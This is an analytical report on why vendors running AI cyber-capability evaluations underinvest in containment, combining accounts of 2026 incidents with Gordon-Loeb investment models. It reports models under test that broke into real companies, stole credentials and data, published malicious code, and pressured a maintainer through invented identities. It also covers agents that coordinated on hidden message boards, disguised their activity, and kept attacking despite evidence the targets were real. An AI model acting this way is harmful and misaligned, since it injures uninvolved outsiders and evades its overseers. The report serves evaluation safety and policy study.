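# Incentives for Security Investment in the Market for AI Assurance Services

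## Who tests AI models, who pays, and who can be harmed

AI assurance covers services that test, audit or certify AI systems and the organisations that build them. A bank or a drug company may buy it to check a tool that its staff rely on. The companies that develop the most capable models, known as labs, buy it too. Labs have their own testers, but before releasing a model they also bring in outside organisations to check whether it can do dangerous things, such as break into computer networks. If the test is not fully contained, the model can act on real machines whose owners have no connection with the lab or the tester.

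The word "assurance" comes from accounting, where an audit checks a firm's records and an assurance engagement also examines the processes behind them. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. It describes an audit as a check for breaches in what a system does, mostly after release. It treats auditing as one part of assurance, which also examines how the developers built the system, continues throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "auditing" for outside verification of a lab's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information, and says it should cover the whole company.

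Most AI assurance work cannot harm third parties. An auditor who reads policies and interviews staff, for example, gives a model no opportunity to attack anyone. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities can harm them, because the evaluator has to let the model attempt the dangerous task or a close imitation of it.

### The organisations that do the testing

Outside evaluators are generally called "vendors" because most of them charge a fee. The term best fits Irregular, a security-testing company in Tel Aviv formerly known as Pattern Labs, which builds simulated networks and measures how well a model attacks them. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Irregular's clients. METR, a nonprofit, studies how far models can carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research, known for testing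 whether models deceive the people who oversee them, also began as a nonprofit. The British government runs its own evaluator, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

Irregular answers to investors and needs repeat business from labs, while UK AISI answers to ministers. Testing carries risk even without a profit motive, as UK AISI showed when it disclosed in August 2026 that models had gone out of bounds in its own tests.

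Labs use outside testers for several reasons, which the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, groups under confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Confirmation means checking the lab's own work, for instance by rerunning its tests. Robustness means testing the same question with methods that the lab did not choose. Supplementation is closer to ordinary contracting and means buying expertise or staff time that the lab lacks. A cyber evaluation can serve more than one of these purposes. Anthropic, for example, uses partners because they offer more varied test scenarios than it could build alone and because their assessments are independent.

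The Forum adds that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. A lab that is unhappy with its vendor therefore has few alternatives, which weakens the usual threat to switch.

### One cyber evaluation, from contract to report

According to Brundage and colleagues, labs that grant access to non-public information usually do so under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the lab has substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. The usual legal tools, non-disclosure agreements and rules of engagement, mostly protect the lab. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mainly lists leaked trade secrets, leaked knowledge of how to get round safeguards, and misuse by a malicious evaluator as the security risks of giving evaluators more access. It was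 published in January 2026, some months before anyone had reason to worry about a model escaping from an evaluator's test.

A fuller agreement between a developer and its outside testers would cover more than confidentiality. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it and its testers agree on a test's scope and decide on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. It also promised to review how they set expectations for isolation, credential handling, monitoring and when to stop a test. Nobody outside the parties knows whether existing contracts cover these points or who pays if a test goes wrong.

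The lab then provides the model. Access may be "black-box", meaning that the evaluator can only send requests and read the answers, or it may include the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluation periods run from less than a week to more than 20 working days, and that Apollo Research and UK AISI had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A vendor with five days to produce results has an incentive to start the runs before checking the network, although no source documents a vendor doing so because of time pressure.

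The vendor builds the test environment. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the vendor hides a piece of secret information, the flag, on one machine in a network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The network may belong to a made-up company, complete with staff documents and internal systems, so that the test better reflects how the model would perform against a real target. In most of the cyber evaluations that Anthropic runs, the environment has no internet connection, and the prompt states this. In some tests, however, UK AISI has connected its test network to the internet so that models could download tools as a human attacker would.

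A model may approach the same task differently each time, so evaluators repeat each challenge and also vary the challenges. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that when Anthropic reviewed its cyber evaluations in July 2026, it had to check 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. People cannot read that many transcripts as they come in, so a leak can go unnoticed for a long time unless somebody pays for automated monitoring.

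At the end, the vendor scores the runs and reports to the lab, which uses the findings to design safeguards and decide on release. The lab has bought a measurement of the model, which does not cover how well the test environment was isolated. A leaky environment can still produce a usable score.

### Why labs lower the safeguards

A model sold to the public has several layers of protection. Its developers train it to refuse certain requests. They also run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs and block what looks like an attack, and they monitor how customers use the model.

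These layers interfere with capability tests. Suppose a model with its classifiers switched on fails to break into the practice network. The evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or the classifier stopped it. The lab needs to know which in order to decide how strong its safeguards should be, since a criminal may find a way around them. Charnock and colleagues use the term "false negative" for a test that misses a dangerous ability the model has. To avoid this error, the lab removes some of the protection before the test. It may disable the classifiers, as UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's models required, or supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse requests.

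In the test runs behind its July 2026 disclosure, Anthropic removed the classifiers and the usual monitoring but kept the model's safety training. Anthropic says that testing without the release safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained", and that those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. In a separate assessment of the same incidents, it describes the production safeguards as a layer of defence that the tests lacked.

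Containment measures keep a model under test from affecting anything outside the test. They include network isolation, checks before a run, monitoring and rules for stopping. Once the classifiers are removed, preventing outside harm depends almost entirely on containment, because the only other safeguard is the model's own training, and the design of the exercise weakens that safeguard. The evaluator has instructed the model to attack and told it that everything in reach is fictional. If the network turns out to be open, a model that believes those statements will treat a real company's server as part of the exercise. Only one of the three models in Anthropic's incidents stopped after finding evidence that its target was real.

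Labs test models before release to find out what they can do, so a vendor must decide how strong to make its containment before anyone has measured the model's abilities. Good containment also costs money because it takes skilled staff. Anthropic names the measures that would have helped in its own case: validating every path to the internet before the start, watching the logs in real time, and reviewing transcripts and network records more thoroughly. Cutting off the internet also makes the test environment less like the real world, so the lab may learn less from the result.

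### The size of the market and what is driving it

The best official figures come from Britain, where the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its first survey of the sector, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, in November 2024. According to the survey, 524 firms supply AI assurance in the UK. They employ 12,572 people and contribute £1.01 billion in gross value added to the economy. Only 84 of the firms specialise in assurance, up from 17 in a 2023 government study, and most of these specialists are small. The other firms are AI developers, diversified firms and companies that do assurance in-house.

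DSIT's later estimates build on the same base. In its first survey, DSIT estimated that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing as it had over the previous five years. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raises the possible figure to £18.8 billion, provided barriers to wider AI adoption come down. The trade body techUK was still quoting the 2024 base in June 2026.

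These totals include consulting and training but leave out nonprofits and academic institutes, so they are a poor guide to the part of the market where tests can do harm. Far fewer than 524 organisations can run a serious cyber evaluation on an unreleased model.

Irregular, founded in 2023, gives a better idea of the money in that group. In September 2025, Irregular (2025) announced that it had raised $80 million, led by the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and that its annual revenue had reached "millions". The Israeli business site CTech reported that the money came in two rounds a few weeks apart, $30 million from Sequoia and then about $50 million from a wider group. ComplexDiscovery gives the reported valuation as $450 million. Because revenue is only in the millions, that valuation depends almost entirely on business the company has yet to win, much of which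 would have to come from a few labs. Irregular therefore has a good deal to lose if those labs stop trusting it.

Demand is rising, partly because governments have begun to ask for outside scrutiny. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models calls on labs that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access. Federal policy in the United States relies on cooperation. Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, creates a voluntary scheme for early government access to new models and, according to ComplexDiscovery, does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

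Governments could also create demand as customers. Brundage and colleagues urge them to include auditing requirements in their purchasing, with the strongest requirements for systems used in health and defence. To maintain quality as the number of auditors grows, they propose an accreditation programme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

An audit need not involve having a model attack a practice network, so some of this new demand will go to accountants and consultants. But auditors who want evidence about dangerous capabilities will need somebody to run the tests, and British assurance firms told DSIT that they struggle to find staff with the full range of skills. The effect of this demand on containment is hard to predict. Busy vendors can charge more and spend the extra revenue on security, but they can also take on more work than they can supervise,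 and less experienced firms may enter the market.

### The lab, the vendor and the outsider

Three parties have a stake in each test. The lab and the vendor have a contract and can bargain over price, scope and precautions. The third party is the outsider, a person or organisation that a failed test can harm and that has no contract with either of them. An outsider did not agree to the test, cannot ask for stronger containment, and may never learn what happened. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, models broke into the systems of three organisations, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

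Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. For example, if a vendor skips a network check to save a day's work, and a model then steals a stranger's passwords, the stranger, not the vendor, has to repair the damage.

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss and cannot observe the care taken. It can arise between the parties to a contract as well as toward people outside it. A vendor may take less care if it expects the lab to take the blame and cover the cost of fixing the damage, and a lab may do the same if it assumes the vendor has checked the network.

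Quality is hidden when buyers can't tell good work from bad at the time of purchase. DSIT concedes that the quality of assurance services sold in Britain is "currently unclear". The facts can be slow to emerge even after a failure. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that Irregular declined to say whether the same flaw had affected other clients, citing an ongoing investigation. That may be a sound reason not to comment, but it leaves prospective customers with little information for judging the firm's work.

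A vendor spends enough on containment if it keeps adding precautions as long as each extra pound prevents more than a pound of expected harm to itself, its client and outsiders. A vendor that depends on a few labs has good commercial reasons to avoid a scandal, so it will take some precautions. Whether it takes enough depends on how much of an outsider's loss the vendor ends up bearing, and an outsider who never notices the break-in will not seek compensation.

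## The containment failures disclosed in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and UK AISI disclosed that AI models had acted against real systems or real people during cyber evaluations. Models from all four companies did so in test environments that Irregular had built. The other two cases happened in a test that OpenAI ran itself and in one that UK AISI ran. The public did not learn of the failures in chronological order. The earliest known one dates from January, but Anthropic only found it in August.

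### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In the first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that several of its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of advanced hacking ability, without an outside vendor. The classifiers were off, and the models were less inclined to refuse.

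OpenAI had isolated this test, permitting only one connection, through a program that fetched software packages for the models. The models found a flaw in that program that its maker did not know about, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and then entered Hugging Face's production database to get the answers to the benchmark. Here the models defeated a barrier that was in place and working as designed, whereas in the other 2026 cases they reached the internet through a connection that somebody had left open or opened on purpose.

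Hugging Face's own security team detected the intruder, began to contain it and disclosed the attack in the week before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI says its security team had also spotted the anomalous activity. In an update on 28 July, it added that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations.

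Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the case with OpenAI's cooperation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR published on 26 August, reports that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board.

OpenAI's wider review then found that its agents had also used a German wiki to swap answers and ways around restrictions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Investigators believe the same agents left messages on a high school chemistry wiki and on the personal sites of some Polish tech workers. OpenAI describes the wiki activity as separate from the Hugging Face breach. The harm to those site owners looks small, but they had even less connection with AI testing than Hugging Face did.

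After the breach, OpenAI tightened controls on its infrastructure and accepted that this would slow its research. TechSpot reports that it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Hugging Face has not published a figure for its losses. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams called the breach "a serious and costly attack" and noted that Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement. They also complained that the only people to examine the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) shows that the matter had reached a Senate subcommittee by the end of September. Painter is METR's president.

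### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic began its search on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified three incidents. It told Irregular and contacted the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July.

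The three incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, all of which took place in or through Irregular's environment. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, which was false, and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. Neither company had noticed the open connection. Anthropic calls the cause a misconfiguration and attributes it to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular.

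Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models. The fictional company it had to attack shared its name with a real one. When the model struggled to reach the simulated target, it found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took credentials and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of production data. The model recognised at some point in each run that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.

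In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. The model had not picked the company as a target and had no information about it when it published the package.

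PyPI's security systems removed the package. Anthropic says it was online for about an hour, but Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter, checked the registry's public log and found that PyPI had quarantined it within 18 minutes of its publication on 18 July. Hakan also notes that the popular package it resembled had about 778,000 downloads that day. The damage could have been far greater if PyPI had reacted more slowly, and neither Irregular nor Anthropic had any part in its response time.

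The last incident involved an unreleased research model. When it could not reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it identified the system as real and stopped the attack.

The earliest of these three incidents dated from April, so at least one break-in had gone unnoticed for about three months. At this stage Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation, but it changed its view in September.

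### OpenAI and Meta report on the same vendor

On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved in a similar incident, which OpenAI disclosed on 4 August. In this case too, the model had been told that it had no internet access, and it exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. It also found and used credentials for operating the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

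Meta confirmed its own case the same week. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports Meta's account that in early July a prerelease version of its Muse Spark 1.1 model took advantage of a security flaw, obtained information and altered the database behind a website. To investigate, Meta's security staff went through over 10,000 activity records. It is unclear from this account who first noticed the problem.

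### The UK AISI incident

UK AISI also reported on 4 August. Its *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. As usual in its cyber testing, the institute had switched off the labs' classifiers and deliberately switched on internet access, whereas in Irregular's case a connection had been left open by accident.

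In 10 of the 122 runs, models took 19 actions outside the intended scope. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs with its own model, Mythos 5, or about a fifth. Those nine runs account for 17 of the 19 actions. The other two came from one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the most serious episode, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run malicious code. Another agent left public notes offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts and materials left behind.

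None of the serious attempts worked. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. The institute found no real-world harm but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. That vigilance came from outsiders who were unpaid and did not know they were part of a government test.

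As far as its report shows, UK AISI noticed the problem before any outsider complained. On the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, its security team saw unusual data leaving a test system. The team ended all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. The institute had no tool built to monitor the evaluation as it ran, so the alert came from its general monitoring.

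AISI lists several causes. The task was very hard, and in a number of runs faulty prompts made it appear impossible to the agent without going out of scope. In other runs the agent went out of scope even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly, so the prompts are only a partial explanation. The institute had also not given the models rules for using the internet. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

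UK AISI's failure rate of 10 in 122 comes from one difficult exercise with internet access. Anthropic's rate of six in 141,006 covers many different evaluations, and most of its cyber tests have no internet connection. The difference between the rates therefore does not show that UK AISI was far more careless. It does suggest that out-of-scope behaviour may not be rare when a capable model has an open internet connection and a task it cannot easily finish.

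Outside experts disagreed about where the fault lay. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved. In her view, people asked a system to hack and it did. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, put more weight on the models. He said labs have enormous financial reasons to stop them behaving like this but have not managed to. If Hobbhahn is right, evaluators will have to rely on containment for some time rather than wait for better-behaved models.

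### Irregular's own account

*Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular's account published in August, attributes most of the problems to its controls on internet access, saying that it had made that access available unintentionally. The paper focuses on one evaluation, in which a model had to help a malicious employee get a company's data. Engineers had chosen a fictional name for the company, but their check missed a little-known real domain that matched it. In a handful of runs, models from different labs attacked the real site. In one instance, a model went to another site with a similar name and collected credentials that someone had posted publicly.

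The company says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. A typical job involves at least thousands of simulations. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a vendor running 5,000 per job would average one failure every two jobs. Irregular also usually has to finish the work in 48 to 72 hours, which leaves little time for anyone to read the logs.

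Cyber evaluations are hard to monitor because the model is supposed to attack. Most existing tools are built for ordinary network security, where signs of an attack are a reason to raise the alarm, so they flag the model's legitimate work as well. A useful monitor has to know which machines belong to the exercise. Irregular says the industry lacks good tools for this.

Its account differs from those of its clients in several places:

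- Irregular traces the issue to a "single evaluation scenario" and says that the disclosures by different labs were not materially separate incidents. Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The matching name explains only one of them, and has nothing to do with the PyPI package or the scan of 9,000 targets. The accounts fit together only if "the issue" means the open connection, and then it was not confined to one scenario.
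- Irregular blames its own setup and a human oversight over the name, while Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" implies that the two companies had different ideas of what the environment allowed. Irregular half accepts this, since it plans to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers.
- Irregular stresses that the instructions gave models the internal addresses where they would find the target. Anthropic stresses that its prompts did not confine models to those addresses.
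- An Irregular spokesperson told Martin that the incidents did not involve a "sophisticated cyber action". As Martin notes, that sits awkwardly with Anthropic's description of the lengths to which Mythos 5 went to publish its package.

Irregular also wrote that it had timed its account to come after all relevant customers had commented publicly. Google had not yet commented, and did not do so until September.

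The company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a plainer explanation at a conference in London on 3 November. According to Bloomberg, as relayed by EconoTimes, he said that Irregular had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and had corrected the error the same day. He also cited time pressures. This is the closest any vendor has come to linking a containment failure to haste, although he did not say that anyone skipped a check to meet a deadline.

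### A fourth Anthropic case, and Google

On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revisited the July incidents and reported another, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. As in the July incidents, the same vendor had built the environment, and the break-in happened through an internet connection that should not have existed. The model had tried and failed to abort its task before it broke into outsiders' systems. Anthropic's preliminary view is that this case was no worse than the others.

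The July search had missed it. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search the records so that it could publish quickly, and the agent overlooked a batch of transcripts from tests that turned out to have internet access. Staff found the batch in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

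The January date means models had been getting out of Irregular's environments for about six months before either company noticed. Anthropic's first search undercounted the failures even though the company had every transcript and a strong reason to find them, which shows how hard it is to establish afterward that nothing else went wrong.

The harm was worse than Anthropic had first described. In July, it wrote that Opus 4.7 had extracted credentials and gained access to a database. In September, it said the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

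Anthropic also withdrew its claim that the models had simply been mistaken about where they were. It now thinks they interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task and were reckless about the consequences. To test this, its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped on its own in July also looks less reassuring now, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

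Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise, but still did poorly. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is unsure how far these results carry over to the real world.

Monitoring also has limits. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A network block does not depend on the model's reasoning, and Anthropic thinks none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

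Google's case became public later in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported it and Google confirmed the details. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) describes how Gemini models got out of an Irregular test in May and entered three companies' systems by using publicly exposed login details or guessing a weak password. The fictional target again had a real company's name. Google says that the models took no information, apparently because they detected that they were in the wrong systems, and it gave this behaviour as its reason for not disclosing the breaches earlier. Kerns does not say when Google found out. If it knew in May, an early warning to Irregular's other clients could have prevented the July incidents.

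No reliable count exists of the outside organisations affected in the Irregular cases. Anthropic's first three incidents, Google's three companies and one site each for OpenAI and Meta would make eight, plus however many the January run affected. But Irregular's account implies that models from several labs attacked the same domain, so the true number may be lower, with one organisation suffering several of the break-ins.

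### Reviews, repairs and Irregular's business

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview Anthropic's employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The initial eight-week term, which the two sides can extend, would have ended around early November. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. On 31 August, METR (2026) also reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and promised a fuller update.

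UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. In its August report, AISI also said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most of the work could restart. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, several teams had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring of tests as they run and changed how they design evaluations.

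Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed its logs, expanded its manual review of model behaviour and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, but by 3 November it had not announced a publication date, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic has set requirements that outside testers must meet before they can run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

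The commercial effect on Irregular is harder to establish. Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported on 23 September, soon after Google's case became public, that the company was seeking money at more than three times the $450 million valuation reported a year earlier. Irregular may not have raised the money at that price, and investors may be betting on demand for testing in general, but the figure does not suggest that they expected its clients to leave. In their first disclosures, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they looked forward to continuing to work with Irregular. It is unknown whether any lab has since cut back its contracts.

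### Who bore which cost

None of the disclosures puts a sum of money on the losses, so the costs below are mostly in time, data and disruption.

| Case | Lab | Vendor or other tester | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's environments, January to July | Anthropic halted all cyber evaluations and searched about 481 million transcripts. Meta reviewed over 10,000 activity records. Unknown: staff costs, delays to releases, lost customers. | Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed its logs and added staff checks. It was seeking a higher valuation in September. Unknown: lost contracts, refunds, payments to anyone harmed. | Models stole credentials and user data, deleted records and altered a database. Fifteen systems ran malicious code. Unknown: number of organisations, cost of repair, any compensation. |
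| OpenAI's in-house test, July | OpenAI slowed its research, paused some training for two weeks and faced a Senate inquiry. Unknown: cost in money. | No vendor took part. | Hugging Face had to contain and investigate a break-in to its production systems. Models also entered four accounts on other services. Unknown: cost of repair, any compensation. |
| UK AISI's test, July | Anthropic and OpenAI helped to investigate. Unknown: staff costs. | UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests for about two months, began auditing past evaluations and rebuilt its controls. Unknown: cost to the public purse. | A maintainer had to fend off malicious code, and GitHub helped to remove what the agents left behind. UK AISI found no resulting harm. Unknown: value of the time lost. |

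## Why a vendor spends too little when outsiders bear the loss

Around 2000, a few researchers began to use economics to explain why computer systems were so insecure. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), blamed perverse incentives at least as much as weak technology. His first example was fraud at cash machines. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless it could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless, and fraud spread until they could no longer ignore it. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), describe this as moral hazard, because British bank staff took less care when they knew that nobody would take complaints seriously.

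American banks spent less on security than European banks but had much less fraud. A firm can spend its security budget on the wrong things, so a large budget is weak evidence of care. A vendor might spend heavily on protecting a lab's unreleased model from theft, which the lab will ask about, and very little on keeping the model from accessing outsiders' servers.

Home computers are a closer parallel to a leaking test. In early 2000, attackers took over many poorly protected machines and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Anderson, following the economist Hal Varian, observed that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves but would hardly spend $1 to stop their machines from attacking Amazon or Microsoft. The owner of a test environment with an open internet connection is in much the same position, since the damage happens on somebody else's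 network.

Anderson later reduced the problem to two people in *The Threat*, where Alice guards a system and Bob pays when it fails. The Council of Economic Advisers made a similar argument to the White House in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), which said that externalities may lead private firms to underinvest in cybersecurity and that this can be rational.

### How much security is worth buying

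Estimating how far a vendor's spending will fall short requires a model of what security spending achieves. The standard model comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). Gordon and Loeb had in mind a firm protecting its own data, such as a customer list, but noted that their approach could also apply to other assets.

The firm's vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra on security. A successful attack costs the firm L, so its expected loss without extra security is vL. (Gordon and Loeb also multiply the damage by the chance that anyone attacks, but that chance is close to one in a cyber evaluation because the vendor has ordered the attack.) Spending z on security lowers the probability of a breach to S(z, v).

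Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about S:

- A perfectly safe system stays safe whatever the firm spends.
- With no spending, the probability of a breach is v.
- Each extra dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before it. Enough spending brings the probability as close to zero as the firm likes, though never all the way.

The firm's net gain from security is the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends:

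[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

It should keep spending until the next dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

To get an actual amount, one has to choose a formula for S. One of the two families that Gordon and Loeb studied is S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how effective the spending is. When β is 1, the best amount to spend is

z = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

provided that αvL is greater than 1. Otherwise the firm does best to spend nothing, because even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar.

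The model is known for its bound on the ratio of this amount to the expected loss, vL. With x = αvL, the ratio is (√x − 1)/x, which reaches its maximum of one quarter at x = 4. So a firm with β = 1 should never spend more than 25% of its expected loss. For other values of β, the maximum is (β/(β + 1))^(β+1), which rises with β towards 1/e, or about 37%. The other family, S = v^(αz+1), also has an upper limit of 1/e.

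A firm should spend at most 37% of its expected loss, and the best amount is usually well below that. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, a firm with a potential loss of $400,000 and a vulnerability of 0.52 should spend $41,421, about a fifth of its expected loss.

In the second family, very vulnerable systems can cost so much to protect that the firm does best to spend nothing on protecting them. With a potential loss of $400,000 and one plausible value of α, security spending is worthwhile only if the vulnerability lies between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. A vendor, unlike this firm, can refuse to run a test that it cannot contain.

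### When the 37% ceiling holds

Gordon and Loeb left open whether their ceiling applied beyond the formulas they had tried. Lelarge (2012) proved in *Coordination in Network Security Games* that it holds whenever each additional dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

To prove this, let z be the firm's optimal spending and R the expected loss that remains after it. At that point, the next dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, or a fraction 1/R of what remains. Under Lelarge's condition, each earlier dollar spent removed at least as large a fraction of the loss remaining at the time, so the expected loss before any spending was at least R × e^(z/R). Spending as a share of that original loss is therefore at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R), which never exceeds 1/e.

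The condition is natural when a firm can choose among independent protections. If two independent checks each miss a tenth of leaks, together they miss one in a hundred. The firm buys the best-value protections first, so later dollars remove a smaller percentage of the risk. Layers of containment may be less independent. A vendor that wrongly believes its network is closed may see no need to monitor outgoing traffic, and that one mistake would then disable both protections.

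The ceiling can also fail. *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (Willemson, 2006) gives an example that satisfies all of the original assumptions, yet the best spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. With a slightly looser technical condition on the curve, it approaches 100%. In these examples, a firm can remove a threat completely, or almost completely, for a fixed sum, so it has good reason to keep spending until the threat is nearly gone.

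Containment may sometimes be all or nothing. A vendor that physically disconnects a test network from the internet removes nearly all the risk of an attack over the internet, while a partial disconnection does little to reduce it. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the 37% figure as a law for evaluation vendors.

Gordon and Loeb list other relevant limits of their model. The firm in their model is risk-neutral, so it cares only about average losses, and it pays no fixed costs before security starts to work. They exclude catastrophic losses, so their results are of little use for assessing a test that could shut down a hospital network or a power grid. They also ignore attackers who change tactics when defences improve, but an AI model under test may try one route after another for hundreds of steps.

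### Adding outsiders to the calculation

In the original model, the firm bears the whole loss. In 2015, Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, dropped that assumption in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. They divided the loss from a breach into a private part, which the firm bears, and an external part, which falls on others. The firm considers only the private part when it decides what to spend, although the socially optimal amount depends on the total loss.

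The mathematics is otherwise the same, so under the same conditions socially worthwhile spending is at most 37% of the combined expected loss. This ceiling exceeds the firm's own by 37% of the expected external loss. How much the best amount of spending changes depends on the shape of the curve.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the gap. Suppose that a vendor is planning a programme of cyber evaluations and has to decide how much to spend on containment, z, in millions of dollars. The probability of a containment failure is

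0.5/(10z + 1)

so a vendor that spends nothing has an even chance of one. A failure costs the vendor $2 million and outsiders $18 million.

The vendor minimises its own expected cost, 2 × 0.5/(10z + 1) + z, where z is security spending in millions of dollars. The minimum occurs when (10z + 1)² = 10, so the vendor spends about $216,000. Counting everybody's losses changes the 2 to 20. The minimum then occurs when (10z + 1)² = 100, and the best amount to spend is $900,000.

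| Spending on containment ($m) | Probability of failure | Vendor's expected cost, including spending ($m) | Outsiders' expected loss ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
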